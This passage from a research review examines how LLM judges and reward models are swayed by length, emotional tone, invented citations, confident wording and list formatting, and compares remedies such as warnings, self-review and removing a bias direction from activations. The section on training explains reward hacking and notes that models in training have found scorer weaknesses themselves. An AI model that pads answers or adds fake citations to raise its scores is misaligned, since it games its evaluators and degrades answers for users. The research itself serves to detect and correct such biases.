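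The way the length difference was calculated may explain the discrepancy. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and defined the difference as the length of A minus the length of B, but they do not say whether they recalculated it after the swap. If one answer is 100 words longer and the judge prefers it both times, the first order gives a difference of +100 and a verdict of A. The second gives a verdict of B, and the difference should be −100. If it stays at +100, the two verdicts cancel out, and the correlation for a perfectly consistent judge is about zero however much it favours length.

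The size of the reported correlations fits this explanation. With 2,391 pairs, even a judge with no preference for length would typically show a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative, by chance. Yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. If consistent verdicts cancelled out, only the pairs whose verdict changed with the order would contribute, and those made up about 10% of the total for the average judge. Chance alone would then produce correlations of around 0.005, close to the reported values. This does not prove that the researchers made the mistake, but the data they plan to release should settle it. Until then, the low correlations are weak evidence that newer judges ignore length.

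### Lengthened answers graded one at a time

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for testing judges from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The team used it to test four judges that grade a single answer instead of comparing two. They had GPT-4o mini lengthen or shorten answers without changing their facts or intent, then measured how often the judge still gave the expected grade. They also resubmitted unchanged answers to see how stable the grades were.

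| Task | Lengthened | Shortened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE: grading school essays from 1 to 6 | 42.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| HarmBench: identifying harmful answers | 76.7% | not reported | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS: identifying security risks | 65.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% |

These figures are averages over GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On the first two tasks, the judges gave the expected grade to lengthened answers more often than to unchanged ones, so length does not explain the errors there. Only the FORTRESS results suggest that extra length made the judges less reliable. That difference is 18 points, but it comes from only about ten answers per test.

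The percentages also don't show the direction of the errors, since a judge counts as wrong whether it raises or lowers the grade of a longer essay. Dev and colleagues report average errors for the essays, also without direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.4 points on unchanged essays and by 1.1 on both the longer and the shorter versions. A judge that rewards length could produce this pattern, but so could one that grades any rewritten essay less accurately. Llama 4 Maverick had the reverse pattern, with an error of 1.1 on unchanged essays and 0.4 on both rewritten versions.

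Extra explanation may deserve a better grade in a school essay, so it may not be right to assume that the grade should stay the same. On the two safety tasks, the judge decides whether an answer is harmful, so a wrong verdict is a different kind of error from preferring a padded answer.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Several judges appear in more than one of these studies, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation. Llama 3.3-70B had one of the lowest correlations in Norman and colleagues' data, at 0.0011, and the highest expansion score in Soumik's, at +0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.0025 and an expansion score of +0.40. However, Norman and colleagues measured a correlation on ordinary answers, while Soumik measured a preference on altered ones, and both sets of figures have problems.

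Even the padding tests are hard to compare because they use different scoring rules. The 2023 test counted how often a judge chose the padded answer, while a signed score also subtracts the verdicts for the shorter one. GPT-4o's score of −0.04 could come from 24 verdicts for the longer answer and 26 for the shorter, which would be a 48% failure rate under the 2023 rule. It could also come from 48 ties and two verdicts for the shorter answer, which would be a failure rate of zero.

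The older judges' failure counts can also be converted to signed scores. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the padded list in 21 of 23 cases, so their scores would be between +0.83 and +0.91, depending on whether the other two verdicts were ties. All five of Soumik's judges scored far below that. GPT-4 failed twice, so its score could be anywhere from −0.83 to +0.09, depending on how many of its other 21 verdicts were ties. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 score within that range, so there is no sign that they resist padding better or worse than GPT-4 did in 2023.

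The padding ranged from one repeated sentence to an answer nearly three times as long, and the competing answer also mattered. When a padded answer competes with its own original, the two are close in quality, so a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. In Lukassen and colleagues' pairs, one answer is already better before any padding, so the padding has to outweigh the difference in quality. A judge could therefore fail the first kind of test regularly and still pass the second.

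The judge's effect is clearest when the pairs, padding and scoring stay the same. In Yang and colleagues' test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was about four times as sensitive to the stock phrase as the MiniMax models. Hu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B rewarded tripled answers but Llama 3 70B did not. Size does not fully predict whether a judge rewards padding, though, since Qwen2.5-7B rejected most of KC's repeated sentences in English.

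## Other surface features that sway judges, and what training does with them

Length is one of many features that can change a judge's verdict without making an answer better. Researchers test for the others in much the same way. They change one feature of one answer in a pair, such as its tone or layout, keep the substance the same, and count how often the judge's verdict changes.

### CALM and its twelve biases

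Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built this method into a test suite called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). It covers twelve biases, eight of which involve cues that should not matter: length, position, emotional tone, invented citations, famous model names, a claimed majority opinion, irrelevant remarks about an assistant, and an assistant's stated identity. The other four concern whether judges overlook faulty reasoning, favour their own answers, score an answer differently when told it is a revision, and judge more accurately after reasoning step by step.

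For most of these, CALM reports a robustness rate, the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict before and after the change. In the verbosity test, a language model lengthened the worse of two answers to each of 500 maths and science questions, without going beyond the answer's original content. The six judges kept their verdicts in between 88.4% (Alibaba's Qwen2) and 97.7% (GPT-4o) of cases.

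Some verdicts also change when a judge sees the same prompt twice, so Ye and colleagues measured this consistency rate too. Lukassen and colleagues, who reran much of CALM on newer judges, combine the two figures:

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The excess is the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond those that a plain repetition changes. Applied to the published CALM results, the formula gives these values, in percentage points:

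| Judge | Padding | Emotional tone | Invented citation | Claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.5 | 33.7 | 1.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
| GLM-4 | 8.3 | 29.1 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.7 | 33.9 | 5.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 11.0 | 34.3 | 12.5 | 19.4 |

For every judge, emotional tone changed more verdicts than padding did. The judges mostly penalized it, so their accuracy fell when the better answer sounded sad, angry or fearful, and tended to rise when the worse one did. Lukassen and colleagues found the same weakness in typed decision models, where an emotional rewrite of the better answer cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

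The last two columns are harder to compare with the padding column because those tests used different questions, and the two answers to each question were usually closer in quality. Ye and colleagues suggest that irrelevant cues are less likely to sway a judge when one answer is clearly better.

That would also help to explain why GPT-3.5, which failed the repetitive-list test in 21 of 23 cases, kept its verdict in 90.0% of CALM's verbosity cases. The order of the answers may have contributed too. Lukassen and colleagues note that CALM's data always shows the better answer first, which makes a judge that favours the first answer look accurate. When Ye and colleagues swapped the answers, GPT-3.5 changed 43% of its verdicts, more than any other judge. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order in their rerun and found that swapping the answers had little effect on the 2026 LLM judges.

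They also interpret CALM's faulty-reasoning test the opposite way. CALM counts an unchanged verdict as a success even here, but a careful judge should switch to the other answer if the change breaks the better answer's reasoning. On that reading, GPT-4o's robustness rate of 98.4% in this test is a bad result.

### Wrong answers with a better appearance

In CALM's verbosity test, both answers reach the correct result, so a changed verdict matters little. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired a correct answer with a wrong one and gave the wrong one the feature that might sway the judge. Their study, from the US bank Capital One, covers seven biases with 500 pairs each and uses existing datasets for four of them, including verbosity.

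The researchers built the other three tests themselves, using Llama 3.3-70B to rewrite the answers. In the authority test, wrong answers cite invented studies and institutions, while correct answers cite nothing. In the confidence test, wrong answers sound certain and correct ones sound hesitant. In the formatting test, wrong answers have equations and steps with headings, while correct ones are plain text. The researchers read 50 examples of each kind and found that the rewriting had preserved the facts.

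The three judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's small open model Gemma 4 26B. With a standard prompt, Claude chose the correct answer in 94.0% of the verbosity pairs and 78.8% of the authority pairs. Gemma's figures were 76.4% and 51.0%, so it did about as well as guessing when faced with invented citations.

The citations probably explain most of the drop in accuracy on the authority questions. Some of the errors may be unrelated to them, but the main results can't rule this out because they give no accuracy for the pairs before the rewriting. The questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and a judge may get some wrong even without a citation. But the confidence test drew on the same source, and there Claude was right 99.0% of the time and Gemma 92.8%, so hard questions cannot explain most of the drop.

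### A warning or a second look

Yin and colleagues compared two remedies that need no training. One is a warning in the prompt that describes the bias. The other is a self-review, in which the judge checks its first verdict for signs of that bias and then decides again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Feature of the wrong answer | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-review |
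|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confident wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
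| Better formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

The warning about length made almost no difference, and warnings about formatting did no better. Zheng and colleagues put a length warning into their 2023 prompt without testing it, and these results suggest it did little there either. By contrast, a warning was the best remedy against invented citations for all three judges, though only by a small margin for gpt-oss-120b.

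This is plausibly because a judge can discount a citation immediately but has to work through a long solution to check whether the extra text contains a mistake. The self-review gives the judge another chance to check. Self-review raised Gemma's accuracy on the verbosity pairs by 15 points and improved 20 of the 21 results across all seven biases. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's consistency when the answers were swapped, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

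The gain seems to come from looking again with length in mind, since neither the warning nor an unspecific review helped much alone. Yin and colleagues tested the unspecific review by asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. On the verbosity pairs, this raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the review named length and 97.8% when it listed all seven biases.

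The self-review was weakest on citations. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 authority pairs wrong. The self-review corrected 28 of these errors, while the warning corrected 62. In its review, Claude often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The self-review overturned no correct verdicts in this test. The warning appears to have overturned three, since the 394 initially correct verdicts plus 62 corrections would make 456, and the reported accuracy corresponds to 453.

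In all the answer-rewriting tests, the wrong answer had the suspicious feature. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the authority pairs but fail on a correct answer with a genuine source. The design therefore cannot show whether a warning makes judges more careful or just biased against the feature. Lukassen and colleagues' version of CALM could distinguish these effects because it also puts citations and padding on the better answer.

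A separate model can also do the reviewing. Yin and colleagues tried an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases, including verbosity. It helped on the verbosity pairs, raising Gemma's accuracy to 89.4%, but lowered five of the nine results on the three new biases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though it had been trained to detect position bias.

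*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had general-purpose models inspect another judge's reasoning before giving the final verdict. GPT-4o was the best reviewer at catching bias from claimed majorities, citations and distractions, and GLM-5 was the best at catching bias from flattery. A model's own resistance to a bias poorly predicted how well it caught that bias in others. For example, Kimi K2.5 was the most resistant judge on several biases but a weak reviewer of Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning. The paper did not study length bias.

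### Answers recast as lists

CALM and Yin and colleagues started from biases that researchers already suspected. *Auditing the Judge*, by a team from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead examines cases where LLM judges and people disagree and searches for features that might explain why. The team then takes cases where the judge and people agree, adds one of those features to an answer, and counts how often the judge's verdict changes.

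According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the search covered 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list had the largest effect, reversing an average of 28.6% of verdicts. The averages were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrites and, in a separate test, 36.6% when an answer's length changed.

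The two smallest averages may be mostly noise. In CALM, judges changed 7.5% to 14.4% of their verdicts on everyday questions when they were given the same prompt again. GPT-4o changed 7.5%, far below its reversal rates for lists and length.

These list rewrites differ from the 2023 padding, which extended an existing list and left the layout mostly unchanged. Rewriting prose as a comprehensive list changes the layout and may add points the original lacked, in which case some of the reversals would be justified. A judge could reward lists and still reject repeated items, or the reverse.

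The two kinds of test can also give different results for the same judge. Formatting swayed most of Soumik's judges more than length did, but it hardly affected GPT-4o, which reacted strongly to the list rewrites. In Soumik's signed score, verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, while a reversal rate counts every change. The list rewrites may also have changed more than layout, a common problem when a model does the editing. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set of GPT-4 rewrites meant to add rich formatting or references, and cautions that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

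The Microsoft and Yonsei team corrects the verdicts without changing the judge. They use a regression to estimate how much each feature shifts the verdicts, then subtract that effect, much as a length-controlled win rate does for length. EconoTimes reports that this method corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

### How a bias gets into a trained model

When a judge only ranks finished answers, its bias distorts only the ranking, but in training it also changes the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a scorer rates them, and the training procedure makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The scorer can be an LLM judge, or a reward model trained on verdicts from people or from a judge.

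Suppose the scorer adds a small bonus for length to its estimate of quality:

score = Q(L) + b × L

Here L is the length of the answer, Q(L) is its quality at that length, and b is the bonus per word. Quality peaks where dQ/dL = 0, but the score peaks where dQ/dL = −b. If b is positive, the score peaks at a longer length than quality does, so training towards the score rewards the model for adding words that make the answer worse. If b is negative, it rewards the model for stopping too early.

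Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. Flaws that seldom matter in evaluation can matter a great deal in training. Few chatbots write the same list twice, so a judge that rewards repeated lists may still rank chatbots sensibly, but a model trained with that judge will repeat lists more often once it happens to repeat one. Answers without any content have earned top scores on benchmarks that rely on LLM judges, and models in training have found such weaknesses on their own.

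### Reward models that favour long or short answers

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues documented length bias in reward models in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have since tried to remove the bias, with mixed results. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested prompted judges and reward models for twelve biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, were highly susceptible to several.

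*One Bias After Another* examines that Skywork model and four other reward models more closely. For each school maths problem, the researchers prepared a wrong answer averaging about 184 words, a correct one averaging about 171, and a verbose version of the correct one averaging about 477. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. If length doesn't affect the scores, that rate should be the same for the short and verbose versions.

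All five reward models showed a significant difference. The oldest, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-based model, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was verbose, because it rewarded length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

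The researchers corrected both biases inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model turns the answer into a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. The researchers averaged these vectors over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed whatever part of h lies along it:

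h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The reward model computes its score from what is left. The method needs no retraining, and because it removes the information instead of subtracting a fixed penalty, it works on a bias in either direction. On the maths problems, it significantly reduced the gap between short and verbose answers without lowering accuracy on the short ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

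The same test shows why a simple correlation between length and score can mislead. The correction cut the rank correlation from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.267 to 0.305 for the Skywork model built on Llama. The Skywork model gave longer answers higher scores overall even though it penalised verbosity on the maths problems, presumably because the longer answers in the general test were often better.

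To get closer to training, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to the same question. On maths problems, correcting the scores reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. For the general instructions of AlpacaEval, they computed a new verbosity direction, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. These gains are small, and the researchers did not train a model with the corrected scores, so how much such training would reduce padding is still unknown.

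The correction also worked for some other features. Opening a correct answer with an expression of doubt lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, much as confident wording misled some of Yin and colleagues' judges. Removing the direction that corresponds to doubt significantly reduced this effect. The correction did not work for agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer, the reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, and the correction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

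*One Bias After Another* also warns that correcting for one feature can redirect a bias instead of removing it, because these features tend to occur together in the training data. A model that no longer gains from length could still gain from headings, lists or a confident tone.
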